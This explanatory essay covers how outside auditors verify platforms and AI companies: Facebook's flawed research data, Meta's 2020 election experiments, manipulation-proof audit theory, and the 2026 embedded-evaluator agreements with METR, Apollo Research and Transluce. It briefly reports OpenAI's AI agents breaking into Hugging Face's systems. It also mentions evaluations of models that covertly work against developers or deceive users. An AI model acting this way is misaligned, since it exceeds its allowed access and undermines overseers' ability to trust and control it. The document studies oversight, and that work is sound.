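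The US figures were wrong because they left out everyone whose political leanings Facebook could not detect, about half of its American users. Researchers worked with the data for a year and a half before anyone noticed. Then, in August 2021, Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content on its site. Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, found that the report did not match the researchers' data, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook disclosed the error that September.

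Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* reports that, according to King, dozens of papers had relied on the data, though some might have been little affected. The figures for other countries were correct. In The New York Times's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, Cody Buntain, one of the researchers, said that they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

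Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) quickly redid their work in an addendum to an earlier research note, comparing Facebook's data with a separate panel of internet users run by the market research company Nielsen. Fake news made up 2.5% of the clicks that came from Facebook in the panel, but 10% in Facebook's original data. Most of that difference had an innocent cause. Facebook's dataset included only links with more than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they see. When the researchers applied the same cutoff to the Nielsen panel, the share of fake news clicks rose to 7%.

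That still left an unexplained gap of three points, and people had asked whether it came from differences between phones and desktop computers. After Facebook corrected its data, the 10% figure fell to 7% and the gap disappeared. The team's main finding still held. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is a good reason to think it was accidental.

A comparison with independent data had therefore revealed a sign of the error weeks before Facebook disclosed it. An auditor who makes such a comparison should first apply the company's filters to the independent data, as this team did, and then ask the company in writing to explain any remaining gap.

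### Experiments during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta began a more ambitious project on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside academics and chose 15 more. This time the academics could run experiments that changed what real users saw, rather than only analyse a finished dataset.

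The two sides divided the work to keep the academics independent. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They publicly registered their analysis plans before the data was available, so that nobody could change the questions after seeing the results. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any results. Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

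Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent and test new features for the feed. It also kept the raw data, though the academics checked the code and could watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

Invitations at the top of the feed reached 14.6 million Facebook users, of whom 193,880, or 1.3%, agreed to take part, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months, from late September to late December:

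| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw on Facebook | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's order (also tested on Instagram) | Over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or participation |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation |
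| Fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics | The share of such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | No measurable change on any of eight main measures |

The last experiment had 23,377 participants, enough for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They warn that three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of using Facebook, and that people's opinions are especially hard to shift during a presidential campaign.

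The researchers also disclose that on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day, a technical problem on Meta's servers briefly let more like-minded posts back into the feeds that were supposed to have fewer. This hardly affects a three-month average. They could report the problem because they tracked what each group saw on every day of the experiment, an easy precaution that any auditor of a live system can copy.

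### "Independence by permission"

The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours watching its meetings, interviewed 41 people and read its drafts and governing documents. In "Independence by Permission", an article in the journal Science, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations.

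He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. By his standards, truly independent researchers should not rely on the company for all of a study's funding, should have the raw data, should be able to learn from insiders how the platform works, and should decide which work to do first. The project clearly failed on funding and raw data, but his evidence on the other two points is mixed.

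Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits that description, academics asked for data on who was connected to whom on Facebook, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted their paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they hadn't had the data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was working with. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

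An auditor can guard against both by asking for an inventory of the company's relevant data before the work starts, and asking in writing at the end whether the company holds anything else that could change the conclusions. A false answer would be on record. Interviewing former employees also helps, because they know which precise questions to ask.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. The academics agreed, and there were legitimate reasons for the order: experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But the first headlines were mostly good for Meta. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results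 added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (dislike of the other party's supporters). Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and that hardly anyone serious had blamed social media alone.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

In September 2024, *Science* published a letter about a problem with the first experiment. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had compared a newest-first feed with Facebook's algorithm. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures during the experiment, many of them meant to limit false claims of election fraud, so the algorithm was not the usual one. The paper did not report these measures.

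In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what difference this made, using the same dataset of web links that had caused the trouble at Social Science One. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until early March 2021.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed than in the newest-first feed. A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures could explain some of this reduction, but not all of it. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the newest-first feed, the algorithm's feed had 59. If the measures had cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithm's feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, a reduction of 22%. If they applied only from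 election day, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, it would have shown about 68, a reduction of 32%.

The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with two or more reports of misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

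Little is publicly known about most of the 63 measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, discusses 12 from a leaked memo he helped to write for the congressional committee on the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021. Under one kind of measure, Facebook reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by its software, that the post was hateful or incited violence, so a 60% probability led to a 60% cut. Another measure demoted posts with keywords linked to claims of voter fraud. Facebook dropped that one on 30 November and several others in early December, while the experiment was running, then brought them back after the attack. The academics were therefore comparing the newest-first feed with an algorithm that changed more than once in three months.

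The researchers behind the original study stood by their process and results, according to Jackson. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking algorithm might give different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time. Science's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, saw no need for a correction, but he and a colleague published an editorial so that people who cited the paper would know about the concerns.

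If Meta did tell the academics, they were partly at fault, because readers of the paper needed the information too. The experiment is still good evidence about the feed that autumn, but many people used it as evidence about the feed in an ordinary month, for which it is much weaker.

A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep a dated log of every significant change to the system, starting a few months before the audit, and by letting the auditors publish the log. Auditors shouldn't ask a platform to delay an emergency measure during an election, but if they know when a change was made, they can analyse the periods before and after it separately. They should also compare the log with independent data, since a company could leave changes out. That may get harder for auditors of Facebook, which by September 2024 had not updated the dataset of web links since 2022.

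### How much a company can hide after an audit

A company could also pass an audit with a fair system and then replace it. The theory of manipulation-proof auditing, which Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022, puts a limit on how unfair the replacement could be. It assumes that the company answers the auditor's queries with a real model and may switch to another afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the same queries, because otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by asking again.

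The auditor's queries rule out some models, but the company could still use any model consistent with its answers. Suppose the audit measures the gap between the share of men and the share of women that a hiring tool accepts. The auditor finds the largest and smallest gaps that any of the remaining models would produce. The difference between these two values, called the spread, is the most the company could change the gap without contradicting any of its answers.

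Suppose a tool has only eight possible applicants, four men and four women. The auditor asks about two of each, and the tool accepts one man and one woman, so the measured gap is zero. The company could then switch to a model that keeps those four answers but accepts both of the remaining men and neither of the remaining women. That model would accept three of the four men and one of the four women, a gap of 50 percentage points in favour of men. The company could equally create a gap of 50 points in favour of women, so the spread is 100 points.

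Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove a simple formula for a company that could use any model at all:

spread = 2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried).

In the example, this gives 2 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, or 100 points. With 10,000 possible applicants of each sex and 400 queries about each, the spread is 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. Those 800 queries would be plenty to measure a ten-point gap in a model that stayed the same, but they guarantee almost nothing about a model the company is free to replace. No strategy for choosing the queries can beat a random sample, because the formula depends only on how many men and women the auditor asks about.

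The auditor can greatly reduce the spread by knowing what kind of model the company uses. Suppose the tool can accept at most three of the eight applicants. It has already accepted two, so the company can add only one more man or one more woman, and the spread falls to 50 points. Suppose instead that the applicants have test scores from 1 to 8 and the tool accepts everyone above a single pass mark. If the two accepted applicants scored 5 and 6 and the two rejected ones scored 2 and 4, the pass mark must lie between 4 and 5. The auditor then knows the tool's decision for all eight applicants, and the spread is zero.

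Real models fall between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues tested four common types of model on three datasets, which covered school results, reoffending and income. The auditor queried a random 10% of the records. Models flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers were hardest to audit, and their spread came close to the maximum on two of the datasets. On the larger datasets, simple linear models left very little room for manipulation.

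An honest company would probably choose the most accurate version of a model, and on the two larger datasets those versions were fairly easy to audit. But a dishonest company could choose a version that was very hard to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. The researchers conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates from the company that they can verify. They didn't test large language models or recommender systems, which are far more flexible, so queries alone would presumably restrict them even less.

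The spread measures the worst case, not how likely a company is to cheat. It also covers only what a single round of queries can guarantee. An auditor can come back later with new queries and measure the gap again.

### Practical checks and their blind spots

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor draws the sample | Hand-picked cases | Records missing from the list |
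| Live demonstration | Code that doesn't do what the company described | A different version in everyday use |
| Comparison with data from users | Company data that doesn't match what users see | Small differences, and users unlike the volunteers |
| Unannounced repeat tests | Changes made after the audit | Anything that ordinary accounts cannot reach |
| Cryptographic commitment | A swap of the audited model for another | Whether the company ever used that model |
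| Cryptographic proof | An answer that did not come from the committed model | False or incomplete input data |

If the auditors had drawn the sample themselves, there would be no doubt about the five pymetrics projects that the company said it had picked at random. This would not have helped at Social Science One, where the dataset lacked half the users and any random sample of it would have lacked them too. The auditor also has to compare the number of entries in the list with an independent total, or at least with one the company published for another purpose. In the election study, 231 million people in the US used Facebook every month, and the analysis of political news covered 208 million adults whose politics Meta could estimate. The two counts may define users differently, but they are close enough to rule out an omission as large as the one at Social Science One.

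Someone other than the company should also draw the sample of people, if privacy allows. In another of the election experiments, on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, Meta drew the random sample from which participants were recruited.

**Live demonstrations** are quick and help find misunderstandings. At pymetrics, the auditors saw the software at work, and screen-sharing with Meta let the academics see what happened when they changed an analysis. But a company can rehearse a demonstration, so the auditor should choose the inputs on the spot. Some should be cases where the auditor already knows the real system's answer, such as those of volunteers who applied for a job the month before.

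The company may use the demonstration to explain its decisions, and explanations can be false too. If the company says race plays no part, the auditor can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in race, a test that Le Merrer and colleagues describe. A single unequal result would disprove the claim, but if the system treats both applicants the same in all 300 random pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would treat fewer than about 1% of pairs differently.

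Data donated by users is the best check on a platform's own records because the company doesn't handle it. Volunteers can install a browser extension like NYU's Ad Observer, and the auditor can then check whether the company's data includes the items it recorded. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and an extension on a computer records nothing from a phone app. With 400 volunteers, an estimate of the share of people who saw a kind of ad has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the auditor can detect only fairly large discrepancies. A platform that can detect the extension could also treat those users differently.

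Researchers have begun to run whole experiments without the platform's help. In one, they altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X and found that the ranking of posts affected political hostility, according to The Decoder. Tucker and Allen (2025) responded to that experiment in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. They write that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Tucker had co-led the academics in the election study.

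Another study of X used an extension to record people's feeds. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that people switched to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities, while switching people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect. The 2020 experiment tested only the switch to a chronological feed. X is a different platform, but the result suggests that Facebook's algorithm could have influenced people's views before the experiment began, and that turning it off for three months would not have revealed this.

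**Unannounced repeat tests** can catch a company that switches models after the audit. The auditor sets aside some queries, keeps them secret, and sends them from ordinary accounts a few months later, much like the surprise back-checks at Gujarat's factories. These tests suit systems that anyone can use, but not interfaces built for auditors. If a platform reports relevance scores only to auditors, for example, the auditor can't get them through an ordinary account. The auditor can still buy a few ads and check whether people with high scores were more likely to see the ads. Recommender systems also keep learning, so an answer may change even if the company hasn't switched models. The auditor should therefore compare overall results rather than individual answers.

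Cryptography can tie a company to one model without revealing the model. To make a commitment, the company uses a mathematical function to turn the model's file into a short code, which it gives to the auditor. Changing the file even slightly would produce a different code, so the auditor can later confirm that a file is the one the company committed to. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can also prove a statement about the model, such as that the committed model produced a particular answer, without showing how the model works.

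Godinot and colleagues consider certificates of this kind promising, partly because the company would do the heavy computation and the auditor could verify the result with little. They cite a method that certifies the fair training of decision trees, which are much simpler than a platform's ranking system. A commitment takes almost no effort to produce, so an auditor can ask for one in any audit, and for a new one whenever the company updates the model. To show that real users' answers come from the committed model, the company would have to attach a proof to those answers, or run the model in a secure enclave that certifies which program produced them.

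Neither method can show whether the data fed into the model is genuine. Even if Facebook had proved to Social Science One that it had added up its records correctly, the data would still have left out half of its American users.

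## Settling who controls the report

Even after auditors have seen the real system, the company can influence what the public learns about their findings. It may read the report before publication, remove parts of it or announce the results in its own words.

In January 2021 the hiring-software company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. The auditors, from Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA, had studied only one test, for early-career applicants. The Markup reported that several news outlets accused HireVue of presenting a narrow audit as an evaluation of its products in general.

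HireVue replied that it had made the report public and had named the case it covered in the press release. Its chief data scientist said ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that HireVue would have accepted a wider audit. Liz O'Sullivan, another specialist in checking AI systems, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral" and was undermining the whole field.

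The press release caused more of the trouble here than the audit did, and it probably had many more readers. The pymetrics contract would have solved only part of the problem, because it barred the company from editing the report but let it use the university's name in an initial press release. A better contract would have the auditors write a short summary that includes what they did not examine, and require the company to print it whenever it mentions the audit in public. The auditors should also be free to correct the company without asking permission, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise keep them silent while the company talks about the audit.

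### From first draft to publication

Most contracts let the company read the report before publication. This helps catch factual errors and trade secrets, but it also gives the company time to argue. Pymetrics had 30 days to review its report. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, showed four AI companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval. A week may be enough if the auditors have checked facts with staff along the way. The contract should let the auditors publish if the company misses the deadline.

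A company may also want time to fix a flaw before the auditors describe it. This is reasonable if outsiders could exploit the flaw, as with a gap in an AI company's security. A delay is harder to justify for a biased hiring model, because nobody can exploit the bias and the model keeps rejecting applicants in the meantime. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that evaluators recommend a repair period for each problem and later check whether the company has dealt with it.

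A redaction right lets the company remove material from the report. Nearly everything an auditor learns through special access is non-public, so a right to remove "any non-public information" can cover every finding and all the evidence. A narrower right lists what the company may remove. Charnock and colleagues summarise one such list, proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It lets the company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive information, and other people's confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

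A veto lets the company stop the whole report. A milder exit clause lets it block the findings, but the public must still be told that an assessment took place, when, and why. An exit clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that companies cannot block findings.

If companies can block audit reports, the published ones may understate how common problems are. Suppose auditors examine ten companies and find serious problems at four, but three of those four block their reports. Only one of the seven published reports (14%) then shows serious problems, although auditors found them at 40% of the companies. If the companies have to disclose the three blocked audits, readers can at least guess why no findings appeared.

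Some contract terms affect the report before anyone writes it. For example, a company may want to approve the auditors' staff, which makes sense for security but could also let it keep out a harsh critic. The contract can limit the reasons for rejecting someone, require the company to give its reason in writing, and let the auditors publish the number of rejections.

A cooling-off period bars auditors from taking a job with the company for some time after the audit. The pymetrics contract had none. Charnock and colleagues report that nuclear power, banking supervision and financial auditing all use cooling-off periods, and suggest that AI evaluators might also have to wait before joining a competitor. They acknowledge that this would limit people's careers and make evaluators harder to recruit.

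An honest company loses very little by giving auditors the right to describe the audit's limits. This right lets the auditors tell readers what they asked for, what the company refused or removed, and how much that weakened their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency".

### Bank examiners and embedded assessors

These terms became more important in 2026, when AI companies began to embed assessors in their offices. In the first embedded assessment, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, according to Charnock and colleagues. The second was the investigation at OpenAI after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It was planned for two days but took six. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, except for an agreed description of the investigation's scope and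 terms.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for going further. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. But a company may use a model internally long before that, and the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by querying a model.

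In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

The comparison with banks is useful, but the AI evaluators lack the legal authority that bank and nuclear inspectors have. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps staff permanently at banks with assets over $500 billion, and nuclear regulators station at least two inspectors at every US plant. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

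Bank examiners also normally keep their findings confidential, but they still have influence because their agency can order a bank to change. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its main power is to tell the public what it found. A redaction clause can therefore take away much of an embedded assessor's influence, though it would hardly matter to a bank examiner.

### The 2026 agreements compared

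Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started to receive the promised access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic gave them company equipment and a workspace, and let them use its tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team does. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require certain redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

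A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms of its agreement. Apollo Research also published some of its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
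|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records. OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
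| Redactions | Narrow, for certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Right to describe limits | In its November assessments, METR could say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo Research can explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

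OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

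According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), all four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A right to ask for delays gives a company little control unless the assessor has to agree, in which case it is close to a temporary veto.

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI has to approve each team member beforehand, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI itself decides who meets them.

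The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Its staff will test at least one such model, and Apollo Research has argued that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives its users and the public models do not, the public may hear only about the public models.

OpenAI softened this restriction by agreeing that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Someone with authority over OpenAI will therefore see the evidence. But the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment, and readers cannot know whether it acts on what it reads.

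### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The question matters because AI that helps build better AI could leave people less and less time to make it safe.

METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. This comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 days on site for the three investigators at OpenAI. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no money, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

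METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI models. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for tests than other companies' models.

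METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is plausible, because if a report explained how a company had doubled its pace, competitors could copy the method and worsen the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Nor can they check METR's reading of the evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

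For these assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it described in October. METR had started work in August, which may explain the difference. Amodei's narrower list might not have changed the result much, because information that helps competitors is commercially sensitive. Auditors who want a narrow clause should therefore define "commercially sensitive" tightly, for example as a technical detail that a competitor could use directly. A growth rate or a safety test result would not normally qualify.

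Because METR had the right to describe the redactions, its report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues note that METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* did not mark every place where supporting context was missing.

Anthropic also allowed unfavourable findings to be published. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private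 figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have compared the two versions. The comparison is good evidence that METR's access was real and that Anthropic did not suppress every awkward result, but it reveals little about how strong the redacted evidence was.

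A second evaluator could check that evidence by reading the unredacted report under the same confidentiality terms and stating only whether it agreed with the conclusions. This would work best if the second evaluator had different funders and methods from the first, since two similar teams could misread ambiguous evidence in the same way.

### What employees may tell the assessors

Assessors learn a lot by talking to staff, who often know about undocumented problems. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around assessors, or move sensitive discussions to places the assessors cannot see. Companies, meanwhile, worry that someone will reveal secrets unrelated to the assessment.

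A dispute at OpenAI showed how this can go wrong. In October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

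The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to inform an evaluator. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor have a strong reason to say as little as possible.

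The agreement with Apollo Research, signed a month later, also restricts how the assessors can use the answers. Suppose four engineers tell Apollo Research that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, for instance from the test records. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, and may protect engineers whom their managers could otherwise identify. It also gives OpenAI some control over whether facts that were never written down can be published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

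A contract can reduce the uncertainty for staff. Before an assessment starts, the company can give every employee a written list of permitted topics and a secure way to contact the assessors. It can promise not to punish anyone for answering in good faith, and let a neutral person decide whether an employee broke the rules. The assessors should choose whom to interview and hold some interviews without managers present.

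Assessors also need legal protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise that the company will not sue assessors for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract should also preserve any legal whistleblowing rights and set out what happens if a court demands the assessors' notes. Otherwise, companies may withhold board minutes or incident reports for fear that sharing them will help opponents obtain them in a lawsuit.

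### Critics, and the AEF-1 standard

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too closely tied to the company, had too few people and lacked secure authority. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of them. Gyges praised this candour but pointed out that financial auditors face stricter rules, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

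Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but also wants them to have expertise in advanced AI. Most people with that expertise have worked or socialised with people at AI companies. Charnock and colleagues therefore think excluding everyone with past ties would be impractical, and prefer disclosure and proportionate limits. They also suggest rotating evaluators between assessments, or having colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings.

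The November assessment only partly answers Gyges's criticism. METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence that it was independent in practice. But two and a half full-time staff is a small team to assess a large AI company, and Anthropic could take back any power the assessment gave METR.

Critics of OpenAI's agreements focused on access. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of partners and that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce likewise writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

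OpenAI says the agreements are a first phase and part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

The evaluators have tried to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations of AI. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In September the group added an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. It asks that evaluators:

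- keep full editorial control
- have no owners or governors from the most advanced AI companies, and no other significant business with them
- accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings
- be open about their methods, findings, access and terms

The letter also asks companies to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

Transluce's pilot meets much of this, since it takes no fee and has published its terms, but its editorial control does not extend to internal-only models. Goodfire fits the letter's definition of independence less easily. Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles a contractor's, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which he takes as a sign of its motives. But a company that might still sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

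The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 itself is too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he invents an evaluator called Andy, who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father invests in the company, and his charity funds the group. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy also worries that a bad report will end his access, so he writes a favourable one.

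The example combines several gaps that Bak-Coleman finds in the standard:

- Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
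- It cannot stop a company from using future access as a reward.

A contract can close most of these gaps. It can ban evaluators and the company from discussing jobs during an assessment and for a year afterwards, and require evaluators to report every time the company raises the subject. It can also extend disclosure rules to cover close relatives and large donors.

Future access is a harder problem, because an unpaid evaluator may value access more than money. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its report on the pilot while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next. The two sides could remove this pressure on Transluce by signing the second agreement before the first report is ready.

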